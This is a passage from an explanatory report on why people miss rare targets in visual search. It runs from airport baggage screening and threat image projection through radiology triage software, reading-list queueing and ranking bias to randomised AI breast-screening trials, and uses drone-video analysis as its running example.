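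Mitroff and Biggs saw the same pattern in data from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in X-ray images of bags. Their paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, covers millions of searches. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players found those only 27 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Players have less at stake than screeners, but a laboratory could not practically show people enough bags to study items this rare.

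Training doesn't remove the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new American screeners on five sets of images, with banned objects scarce in all but the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners did better in that set and kept the improvement when the objects became scarce again.

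The best workplace evidence comes from medicine. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a setting where half the cases had cancer. The miss rate was 30 percent in the clinic and 12 percent for the same cancers in the later reading, according to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets in a fairly easy medical task.

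### A stricter standard or an early stop

People might miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before calling something a target, or because they stop searching each picture sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that includes both, as an identification threshold and a quitting threshold.

Signal detection theory can help to tell them apart. The earlier comparison of radiologists with and without software used $d'$, the ability to distinguish targets from everything else. Its companion is the criterion,

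$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

where $H$ is the share of targets found and $F$ the share of empty pictures in which a person reports a target. It is zero for someone with no leaning either way and rises as the person becomes more reluctant to say yes. A searcher who only gets stricter loses both hits and false alarms, and $d'$ stays put. A searcher who looks at less of each picture also loses both, but in roughly equal proportion, and $d'$ falls.

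Fleck and Mitroff repeated the 2005 experiment in 2007 and published both error rates in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. The last two columns below are derived from those rates.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

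If people had merely quit after searching about three quarters of each picture, misses would still have risen from 10 to 31 percent. But false alarms would have fallen only to about 0.54 percent, and $d'$ would have fallen to about 3.0. The figures therefore fit a stricter standard better. However, each row comes from only ten people, and each false-alarm rate from only four to seven wrong answers, so the close agreement in $d'$ is partly luck.

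Caruso and colleagues reached the same conclusion from 62 comparisons in 29 publications. Rarity shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but didn't reliably change $d'$. Professionals were affected at least as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects, which suggests that some weak results were never published. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

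People also stop searching early when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that they look at fewer objects per image. But speed can't be the whole explanation. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier (2010) quotes an experiment in which 98 percent of simulated bags held a target. False alarms rose, as a looser standard would predict, but people did not rush their frequent "yes" answers. A 2024 paper on moving displays, which resemble drone video more than a still X-ray does, is titled *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*.

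People may also miss rare targets because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, which compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10 or 50 percent of the time. If they are right, advice to apply a looser standard will do little for an analyst whose mind is wandering.

Fleck and Mitroff had a simpler explanation, that people often see the target just after pressing the "absent" key out of habit. When they let another ten people correct their previous answer, misses fell from 8, 19 and 27 percent to 4, 10 and 10 percent at the three levels of prevalence. They concluded that rarity itself may not be a general cause of misses. Later experiments still found more misses for rare targets, even when people had to slow down and could correct themselves. A slip of the finger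 is also a poor explanation for what happened in the hospital, since radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

Being stricter when targets are rare is reasonable if all errors are equally bad. With prevalence $p$, and $C_F$ and $C_M$ for the costs of a false alarm and a miss, the best criterion is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}\right).$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and $d'$ is 3.7, the best criterion rises from 0 when half the pictures hold a target to about 1.05 when 2 percent do. The criterion of Fleck and Mitroff's participants rose a little less, from 0.6 to 1.4. But if missing a weapon is 1,000 times as bad as opening a harmless bag, the best criterion at 2 percent is about −0.8. A screener who used it would open 15 percent of harmless bags and miss fewer than one weapon in 200. The participants were told to treat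 the task as airport security and miss nothing dangerous, but they still became less willing to report a tool as tools became rarer.

### Threat image projection

Airports counter the effect with threat image projection (TIP), in which a computer inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the live image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe the process in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The system picks a threat from a library, chooses its position and angle, and blends it into the bag's image so that its colour, brightness and edges match. When the screener flags it, the system reveals that the threat was fake.

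Threat image projection (TIP) systems record every response and calculate the share of planted threats that each screener finds. Many countries require TIP. At many airports under European Union rules, a screener who falls below a minimum score must retrain and pass an image test before going back to work.

Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88 percent of the planted threats, and earlier studies reported between 80 and 90 percent. That figure doesn't establish what share of real weapons screeners would find. It ignores false alarms, so it can't distinguish a skilled screener from one who flags almost everything.

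Some planted images also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 stored TIP images, and estimated that 34 percent showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65 percent for trays of loose items and 8 percent for bags and suitcases. Among the bags, flaws were rarer where clutter or overlapping objects made the threat harder to see. The unrealistic images are therefore probably easier to spot, which would raise the score. The researchers still think TIP serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images looked realistic.

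It is hard to establish at a checkpoint whether TIP helps screeners find real weapons, because feedback there is one-sided. Becker, a psychologist at Michigan State University, tested the principle with Rodriguez and other colleagues in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). Students searched for a T among similar shapes, and 10 percent of displays contained one. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T and circled it afterwards.

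The plants helped students find only the kind of target that was planted. In a second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted letter was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, students found 75.6 percent of the targets with plants and 68 percent without. They examined about as many shapes either way, but with plants they looked first at the shapes that resembled the letter they had met most often, which may explain why the benefit was limited to that letter. A fourth experiment suggested that the plants work by making targets seem more common, so the feedback may not be essential. An airport whose library of test images contains many pistols may be training its screeners to look for pistols.

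Other attempts to reduce the effect have had mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven methods, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare ones. The bursts also raised false alarms, which Becker's planted targets did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases led to no better detection than having two people read each scan. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, from 2025, reports success with motivation and with misleading feedback about performance. An employer could hardly use false feedback for long, because staff would stop believing accurate feedback too.

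Feedback may contribute to the misses. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "no" in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they were right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate the effect for workplaces where feedback is scarce. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and participants still missed 31 percent of targets, although a message before each set showed how rare the targets would be.

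Covert tests, in which officials try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint, gave a far worse result than the TIP scores. In a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security, airport staff failed to stop 95 percent of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives 95 percent as a miss rate for baggage screeners, probably from the same test. But a checkpoint can fail even if the baggage screener misses nothing, because a tester may hide an item on the body, which the baggage X-ray doesn't cover, or a colleague may fail to find an item in the bag after the screener spots it. Testers also choose hiding places to defeat the search, while TIP software only needs somewhere to put the image. The test is more than ten years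 old, so it is weak evidence about today's checkpoints.

### Rare targets in a filtered queue

In the example of 100,000 drone clips, filtering raises the share that contain a target from 0.1 percent to about 4 percent at the looser setting A and 23 percent at the stricter setting B. On the evidence above, analysts should notice a larger share of the targets in either queue than they would in the raw stream. This advantage is separate from the hours filtering saves, and it is greater at B.

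This effect is unlikely to make B the better setting for finding targets. At A, the share of clips with a target lies between the 2 and 10 percent conditions in Fleck and Mitroff's study. If analysts notice targets about as often as the study's participants did, they would find between 62 and 73 of the 90 targets they receive. At B, the share lies between the 10 and 50 percent conditions, and they would find 49 to 54 of 60. Even if analysts at B found all 60, those at A would match them by finding two-thirds of their targets.

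The gain also goes mostly to the targets that the software already handles well. In the same example, B passed 52 lorries in the open but only 8 of the 45 under camouflage netting, so open lorries make up 20 percent of the analysts' queue and netted ones 3 percent. If people respond to how often each kind appears, as they did in the mixed experiment and the mobile game, analysts will, like the software, miss netted lorries more often than open ones, even if the two are equally easy to see.

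### Planting targets ahead of the filter

TIP plants its targets after any filtering, so it tests only the person. A military unit could do the same by adding clips with known targets to the analysts' queue. If it added them to the raw stream instead, it would test the filter as well. With $n$ planted clips, of which the filter passes $k$ and analysts then find $m$, the estimates are

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{share noticed} \approx \frac{m}{k}.$$

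Because the unit planted the targets, it knows how many there were to find, which it never knows in normal operations. With about 370 planted targets, it could estimate a recall near 60 percent to within 5 percentage points.

Planting them all in one batch would spoil the second estimate. At setting B about 222 would reach the analysts, nearly doubling their queue and raising the share of clips with a target from 23 to 58 percent. The analysts would then probably spot more of the targets than on a normal day. Ten plants in each of 37 batches would add only about six clips to each queue and barely change the share. Evans and colleagues spread their mammograms over nine months for this reason. An airport that uses TIP to keep its screeners alert wants enough plants to raise the share of targets, so it is hard for one programme to both improve performance and measure it.

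The estimate of recall depends on which targets are planted. Targets that analysts confirmed at setting B are the easiest to obtain but give the worst estimate. They have all passed the filter already, so recall would again come out at 100 percent. Targets from elsewhere avoid this problem but can have the wrong mix of types. The filter catches about 95 percent of lorries in the open and 18 percent of netted ones, so a library with nine open lorries for every netted one would give a recall of 87 percent when the true figure is 60. Reporting recall separately for each type would show the weakness, but the unit can't calculate the right overall figure without knowing how often the enemy uses netting.

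A detector may also react to the traces of editing that digital insertion leaves. Screeners in the TIP study disagreed about flaws in colour and edges, and mostly saw none, but a model that computes its score from pixel values might respond to differences that no person notices. This could make the result too high or too low, and nobody could tell which from the score.

An inserted image also tests only the steps after the point of insertion. A false balloon track added to NORAD's data after the velocity gates would have reached the screen and shown that operators could see balloons. Releasing a real balloon would have tested the gates too. Driving a lorry under camouflage netting through an area a drone watches would test where the sensor points, what it transmits, the detector and the analyst together. Each such test costs far more than inserting an image, so a unit could run only a few,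 enough to expose a gross failure but not to estimate recall.

Signals agencies have good reasons not to read a random sample of the traffic that their search terms discard, but they could test the terms with planted messages. An agency could send its own messages over a link it taps and count how many the terms pick up, without reading strangers' email. The result would depend heavily on who wrote the messages, since an author who knows the terms will tend to use them.

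Planted test images also carry a danger in military use that they mostly don't in airports. A TIP image disappears as soon as the screener responds, but a false lorry could pass from an analyst's screen to a shared map and from there to someone choosing targets. The unit would need to give each planted item a label that is hidden from the analyst but keeps the item out of every other system, and it would have to test the label too.

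A library of planted test images leaves out any object its makers never considered. A commander can reduce this weakness by asking outsiders to try to get something past the sensors in any way they like, as covert testers do at airports. The outsiders might use a donkey cart, for example.

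## Reading lists that software puts in order of urgency

Radiologists work from a reading list, the queue of scans waiting for a report, and many departments read scans in the order they arrive. Triage software moves scans that look urgent to the front. Because every scan stays on the list, this looks like the mildest form of triage, as long as someone reads to the end.

### The US rule for triage software

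In February 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that looks for signs of stroke on scans. The decision created a new category of device, which the agency added to federal regulations as section 892.2080 of title 21. According to FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), software in this category notifies chosen clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is ready. It doesn't point to a place in the image, and it "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The section was still in force under the same title in July 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

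One risk the FDA lists for triage software is that notifications may delay the review of other patients' images. The agency relies on testing and labelling to limit this risk. Manufacturers must show that their software provides effective triage. The FDA gives faster review of the prioritised images as an example of such evidence, but it doesn't explicitly ask how much longer other patients wait.

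Some triage software reorders the reading list, and some only flags cases. The company Lunit sells a chest X-ray product that only flags cases and "does not alter the order or remove cases", according to a copy of its clearance on the Innolitics website. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review article, cites an analysis of 38 studies in which reordering cut the time to a report by 43.7 percent, while passive notices cut it by 7.6 percent.

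### Nine scans an hour, then twelve

Suppose scans reach one radiologist at random moments, nine an hour on average, and she takes about six minutes over each, sometimes much longer. She can read ten an hour, so she has a little time to spare, but scans arrive in bunches and a long case holds up the ones behind it. With $\lambda$ for the scans arriving per hour and $\mu$ for the scans she can read per hour, the average wait before she opens a scan is

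$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)} = \frac{9}{10 \times 1} = 0.9 \text{ hours},$$

or 54 minutes. This is the baseline model of Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, a paper by FDA researchers.

Now suppose software flags one scan in ten. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand and then takes any flagged ones before the rest. A flagged scan waits for the one in hand, which costs $\lambda/\mu^2$ hours on average (5.4 minutes), and for any flagged scans ahead of it. An unflagged scan waits for the whole queue, and also for flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it. With $\lambda_f$ for the flagged scans arriving per hour, here 0.9, the two average waits are

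$$W_f = \frac{\lambda/\mu^2}{1-\lambda_f/\mu}, \qquad W_u = \frac{W_f}{1-\lambda/\mu}.$$

These are a simple case of the formulas in a second FDA paper, *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). The table applies them to a quiet department, the one just described, one that is almost full, and one that receives more scans than it can read.

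| Scans arriving per hour | Average wait in arrival order | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 min | 3 min | 6 min |
| 9 | 54 min | 6 min | 59 min |
| 9.8 | 294 min | 7 min | 326 min |
| 12 | keeps growing | 7 min | keeps growing |

Reordering the list does not add reading time. At nine scans an hour, each flagged patient's scan is read 48 minutes sooner, and the nine unflagged patients who arrive for each flagged one wait about 5 minutes longer apiece, for the same total of 48. The delay is well worth it if the flagged patient is having a stroke. Even a stroke patient whom the software misses waits only 5 minutes longer on average. Thompson and colleagues found that triage software helps most in busy, short-staffed departments, and the third row is consistent with that.

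When twelve scans arrive each hour, the radiologist reads the 1.2 flagged scans and has time for 8.8 of the 10.8 unflagged ones, so about two scans an hour, or 48 a day, go unread. If she takes the unflagged scans in arrival order, the backlog grows and each new scan waits longer than the last, until the hospital finds more readers or gives up on the backlog. If the software sorts the whole list by score, newer scans keep moving ahead of the two lowest-scoring scans in every twelve, and nobody reads those two.

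The software still fits the FDA's definition because it has removed nothing from the queue, but the patients at the bottom are no better off than if a filter had discarded their scans. As in the clip example, a shortage of readers has had the same effect as a higher threshold, and this threshold will change whenever a reader is absent. Flagged patients still wait only 7 minutes, so a hospital that tracked only their waits would not notice the problem.

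Hospitals probably receive scans faster than they can read them for only part of the day. If twelve scans arrive each hour for eight hours and a radiologist reads ten an hour, 16 are left unread. If arrivals then drop to five an hour, the radiologist clears those 16 in a little over three hours. Military units that collect video all year round have no such quiet period, so the bottom of their lists stays unread.

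### Patients the software isn't looking for

Most triage devices screen for one disease. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a radiologist reading brain scans from healthy people and from patients with a blocked artery, a subdural bleed or a subarachnoid bleed. Software screened for blocked arteries and subdural bleeds but not for subarachnoid bleeds, which the researchers ranked as more urgent than subdural ones. Patients with a subarachnoid bleed waited considerably longer than they would have without the software.

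Here too, the software's closed set of labels affects a patient's place in the queue. The subdural software occasionally mistook a subarachnoid bleed for a subdural one and moved it up. When the threshold was loose enough, these false alarms saved time for subarachnoid patients instead of delaying them. The researchers call triage devices "double-edged swords" and point out that a study of only the targeted patients would miss the harm. They have no hospital data to confirm the result, since that would require identifying every condition on a real reading list and recording when a radiologist opened each scan.

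Averages can also hide a few very long waits. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays, using arrival rates and reporting speeds from a Hamburg hospital. The software ranked each X-ray by the most urgent finding it detected, out of eight. Pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse, ranked highest, and the software caught 82 percent of those cases. The times below run until the radiologist finishes the report.

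| | Arrival order | Software order | Software order with a maximum wait | Perfect software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, average | 80 min | 36 min | 39 min | 30 min |
| Pneumothorax, longest | 890 min | 1,178 min | 979 min | 320 min |
| Normal X-rays, average | 80 min | 114 min | 114 min | 132 min |

Patients whom the software wrongly put at the end of the list waited longest. Lowering the threshold so that the software missed only 5 percent of cases raised the longest wait for a pneumothorax to 1,293 minutes, presumably because the few cases it still missed now had more false alarms ahead of them. Setting a maximum wait, after which any X-ray goes to the front, worked better and added only about 3 minutes to the average wait for pneumothorax patients.

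The simulated radiologist emptied the list once every 24 hours, so the simulation never included permanent overload. Under permanent overload, the maximum wait would stop working, because every unflagged X-ray would eventually reach the limit and move up the queue, and the list would drift back towards arrival order.

### Waiting times in real departments

Studies in working hospitals mostly report how much faster flagged patients moved through care. ICT&Health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026) describes a San Francisco hospital where software flagged 525 of more than 4,100 women having screening mammograms. The hospital offered them an immediate reading and, where needed, further imaging the same day, which cut the time to diagnostic evaluation from several weeks to about an hour. For women who had cancer, the average wait for a biopsy fell from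 over two months to under ten days. The article gives no waiting times for the women the software did not flag. The team had first run the model on more than 114,000 archived mammograms to make sure it would not flag more women than the hospital could examine, so capacity helped set the threshold here too, but the team planned for it in advance.

In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported on 1,054 chest X-rays in arrival order and, after a four-week break, reported on the same X-rays in an order set by software. The median time from the start of a session to the finished report fell from 563 to 19 minutes for critical X-rays and from 672 to 64 minutes for normal ones.

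Reordering can't speed up every X-ray. In the second round the software also drafted the reports, which cut the median time spent on each X-ray from 2 minutes to about half a minute. The gap between 19 and 64 minutes is better evidence of the ordering's effect, though only 28 of the X-rays were critical. Sridharan and colleagues warn that departments with fewer radiologists may put off the X-rays that software labels normal, making those patients wait longer.

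Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested an AI triage tool for brain bleeds on nearly 10,000 head scans. Radiologists' accuracy fell, and reports on scans with a bleed took longer on average, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

People make mistakes when they order reading lists without software. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* covers 848 cases from hospitals in Wales, 40 of them cancers. Six of the cancers were in the routine queue, where the median wait for a report was 26 working days at the slowest site. In a simulated reordering, software moved all 40 cancers to the front, along with 23 false alarms.

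### Why the top of a list gets more attention

People also favour items at the top of a list because of their position. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues showed this in *In Google We Trust* (2007), an experiment that tracked students' eyes as they used Google. The researchers changed the order of the results for some students, who still strongly favoured the higher links even when the summaries there were less relevant. These students looked more carefully when the order was bad, but were less successful than students who saw Google's own ranking.

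In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) studied searches on the travel site Expedia in which the company had shown hotels in random order. Visitors were more likely to click on a hotel near the top, but once they had clicked on one, its position did not affect whether they booked it.

If analysts behave like the hotel customers, an alert's rank determines whether they open it but not how they judge it. If they behave like the students, they also trust an alert more because it is near the top. The army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" sounds more like the students. Unlike radiologists, neither group had a duty to finish the list, so the experiments apply best to lists too long for anyone to finish.

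Ranking alerts distorts the data engineers use to judge the ranking. Suppose a system ranks alerts for convoys high and alerts for single motorcycles low. It issues 1,000 of each, and half of each are real. Analysts open 90 percent of the convoy alerts and 20 percent of the motorcycle alerts, so they confirm 450 convoys and 100 motorcycles. An engineer who counts every unconfirmed alert as false will conclude that convoy alerts are right 45 percent of the time and motorcycle alerts 10 percent. The ranking will look excellent, but only because analysts opened more of the convoy alerts. If the engineer retrains the system on these figures, it will rank motorcycles even lower. Companies that rank social media posts by clicks face the same problem.

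The engineer can correct the figures by dividing each count by the share of alerts that analysts opened:

$$\frac{450}{0.9} = 500, \qquad \frac{100}{0.2} = 500.$$

The correction works only with the right shares, and a log of opened alerts may not supply them, because an analyst can open an alert without really examining it. Like the correction for biopsies, it also fails for items that nobody checks, such as the two lowest-scoring scans in every twelve.

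### What randomising the order reveals

Engineers can measure the effect of position by changing it at random. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2017) proposed swapping search results between positions for a small share of searches and comparing the clicks. In the example above, a unit could swap 100 motorcycle alerts with 100 convoy alerts. If analysts confirm 45 of the motorcycles in their new places, against the usual 10, then position caused the difference. The total number of finds stays the same, because analysts find 35 more motorcycles and 35 fewer convoys. If the ranking had been right, the swaps would have reduced that total, so it makes sense to randomise only a small part of the order.

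A swap can't show whether analysts accept alerts near the top too readily, because any such bias would apply to the motorcycles too. To find out, the unit would need a second analyst to judge the same alerts without seeing their rank.

A hospital can also test the ordering by switching it on and off at random and following the patients. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues did this with 93,326 chest X-rays in England and published the results in March 2026 as *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. Software read the X-rays throughout the trial but moved suspicious ones forward only on randomly chosen days. There were five such days in each fortnight, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*.

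Reordering the X-rays sped up the reports but little else. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, says the median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours. But patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan whether or not the software reordered the X-rays that day. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the reordering and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. English guidelines call for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and only 477 patients had one that soon. The delay that mattered came after the report, in the wait for scanners and clinic appointments. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use the software to reorder X-rays in this setting.

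In the trial, software and radiologists disagreed on 30 percent of the X-rays, and experts who reviewed the disagreements found something that needed action in 6,750 of them. Fifty-three patients with cancer had X-rays that the software flagged but the radiologist's report did not. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. When the software and the radiologist both called an X-ray normal, there was no disagreement to review and no flag to move the X-ray up the list. Patients in that group who had cancer waited a median of 177 days.

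## Breast screening trials in which software sets scans aside

Breast screening programmes systematically record cancers found after a clear scan, and they are the best measured example of software choosing what specialists see.

Breast screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram every year or two, and radiologists find cancer in roughly six of every 1,000. Most European countries use double reading, in which two radiologists judge each scan independently (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*). In Norway each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (nothing suspicious) to 5 (very probably cancer). If either gives a 2 or higher, a meeting decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers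 per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes twice the reading time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### What interval cancers reveal

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, for instance after the woman notices a lump. In Norway's records for 2004 to 2021, Hovda and colleagues found 1,812 interval cancers among 1,017,208 screening examinations, or 1.8 per 1,000. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, so if every interval cancer was present but missed at screening, double reading caught 76.7 percent of all the cancers.

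Radiologists did not miss every interval cancer, because some of the tumours grew after the scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists to look again at scans of Swiss women who later had an interval cancer. The researchers mixed in 90 normal scans so that the radiologists couldn't assume there was always something to find. The radiologists would have asked for more tests in 37 of 119 cases, or 31 percent.

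In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), Moshina, Larsen and colleagues had radiologists review the scans of 46 Norwegian interval cancers alongside the later images and biopsy results. The radiologists called 8 of the cancers (17 percent) obvious misses, and another 10 had left faint signs that would not necessarily have justified a call-back. In 19 cases they found nothing at the site of the cancer that warranted one. Doctors had diagnosed 17 of those 19 more than a year after the scan, so many were probably new. Moshina and colleagues note that earlier reviews attributed 4 to 40 percent of interval cancers to reader error, depending on the method.

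Counts of interval cancers also leave out some misses. A slow-growing tumour that two radiologists overlook may cause no symptoms before the next screening, where finding it will count as a success.

The number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, is useful for comparing two ways of reading scans. If women are assigned to each at random, tumours that develop after the scan should be about equally common in both groups, so any difference beyond chance comes from the reading. Health authorities have wanted this evidence before allowing software into screening. According to Subelack and colleagues, a review for the UK National Screening Committee gave the lack of consistent results on interval cancers as a major reason for not recommending the software.

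### The Swedish trial, in which a person read every scan

MASAI, in Sweden, was the first randomised trial to report interval cancers for such software. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with software. The software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious places on the image. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

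In interim results reported by Springer Medicine, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the software group, 44 percent fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. Among women with a score of 10, they found about 72 cancers per 1,000, roughly eleven times the software group's average, so the second reader's time went to the scans most likely to show cancer.

The counts below come from Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, and the group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

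| | Software group | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate in the software group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group. A 12 percent reduction is therefore the best single estimate, but the trial does not establish that there was any reduction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. If the software made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 41 of every 100 such trials. Much of the press reported the result as a 12 percent reduction, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) went further and wrote of "significant decreases".

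The protocol Gommers and colleagues used was designed to answer an easier question, whether the software group's rate was no more than 20 percent higher. The upper limit of 18 percent falls just inside that margin, which is what "non-inferior" means in the paper's abstract. To confirm a true fall of 12 percent, with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting it, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had.

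The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from extra cancers found at screening. Radiologists in the software group found 76 more cancers than those in the other group, but the women in the software group later had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 37, so at least half of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some of them would have been found at a later screening, when they were larger, and some might never have done any harm. Any measure that divides finds by finds plus known misses will also rise when a system starts finding more things of doubtful importance.

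The software group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though the researchers present these figures only as description. An outside radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) was impressed, but he noted that the trial covered one country, one program, one type of X-ray machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience.

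The trial is a limited test of filtering because a person still looked at every scan. Scans with low scores had one reader instead of two. Gommers told Clinical Services Journal that the study does not support replacing health professionals with software.

### The Spanish trial, in which nobody read the low-risk scans

In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues in Córdoba compared two strategies for reading the scans of the same 31,301 women. The trial ran from March 2022 to January 2024. In one strategy, two radiologists read every scan without software. In the other, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and classified those scoring 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The two strategies ran in parallel, so the ordinary double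 reading could catch cancers in scans that the software had set aside.

In screening programmes, the recall rate is the share of women asked back for more tests. This is unrelated to a filter's recall, so the table uses "called back". The counts are from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

| | Double reading | Software strategy |
|---|---|---|
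| Scans that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women called back | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Compared with double reading, the software strategy cut the radiologists' readings by 63.6 percent and found 15 percent more cancers. It also called back about 220 more women. About 30 of them had cancer, much the same proportion as among women called back under double reading.

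The researchers had decided beforehand that the call-back rate could rise by at most 5 percent in relative terms. It rose by 14.8 percent, with a confidence interval of 9.0 to 20.6, so even the lowest plausible rise was too large. The abstract calls this "not noninferior", which is easy to misread. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, incorrectly reported that the rate had achieved noninferiority.

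The software set aside 19,917 scans, and OncoDaily reports that 11 of them, or about one in 1,800, showed cancers that ordinary double reading found. Radiologists made 39,834 readings of these scans, about 3,600 for each cancer, compared with about 100 for each cancer in the scans that the software did not set aside. At 50 scans an hour, the speed that MASAI's researchers assumed, reading the set-aside scans twice takes about 800 hours.

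The count also allows an estimate of the filter's recall. Double reading found 198 cancers without help from the software, and the filter had passed 187 of them, or 94 percent, on to readers. Using all 252 cancers that either strategy found would give 96 percent, but this overstates recall, because the 54 cancers that only the software strategy found must all have passed the filter.

Double reading found 24 cancers that the software strategy missed. Eleven were in scans that the software had set aside unread. The other 13, more than half, were in scans that two radiologists had read with the software's help and passed as clear. Software marks can draw readers' attention away from unmarked places, as the earlier experiments showed, and that may have happened here. Two pairs of radiologists also disagree about hard cases without any software.

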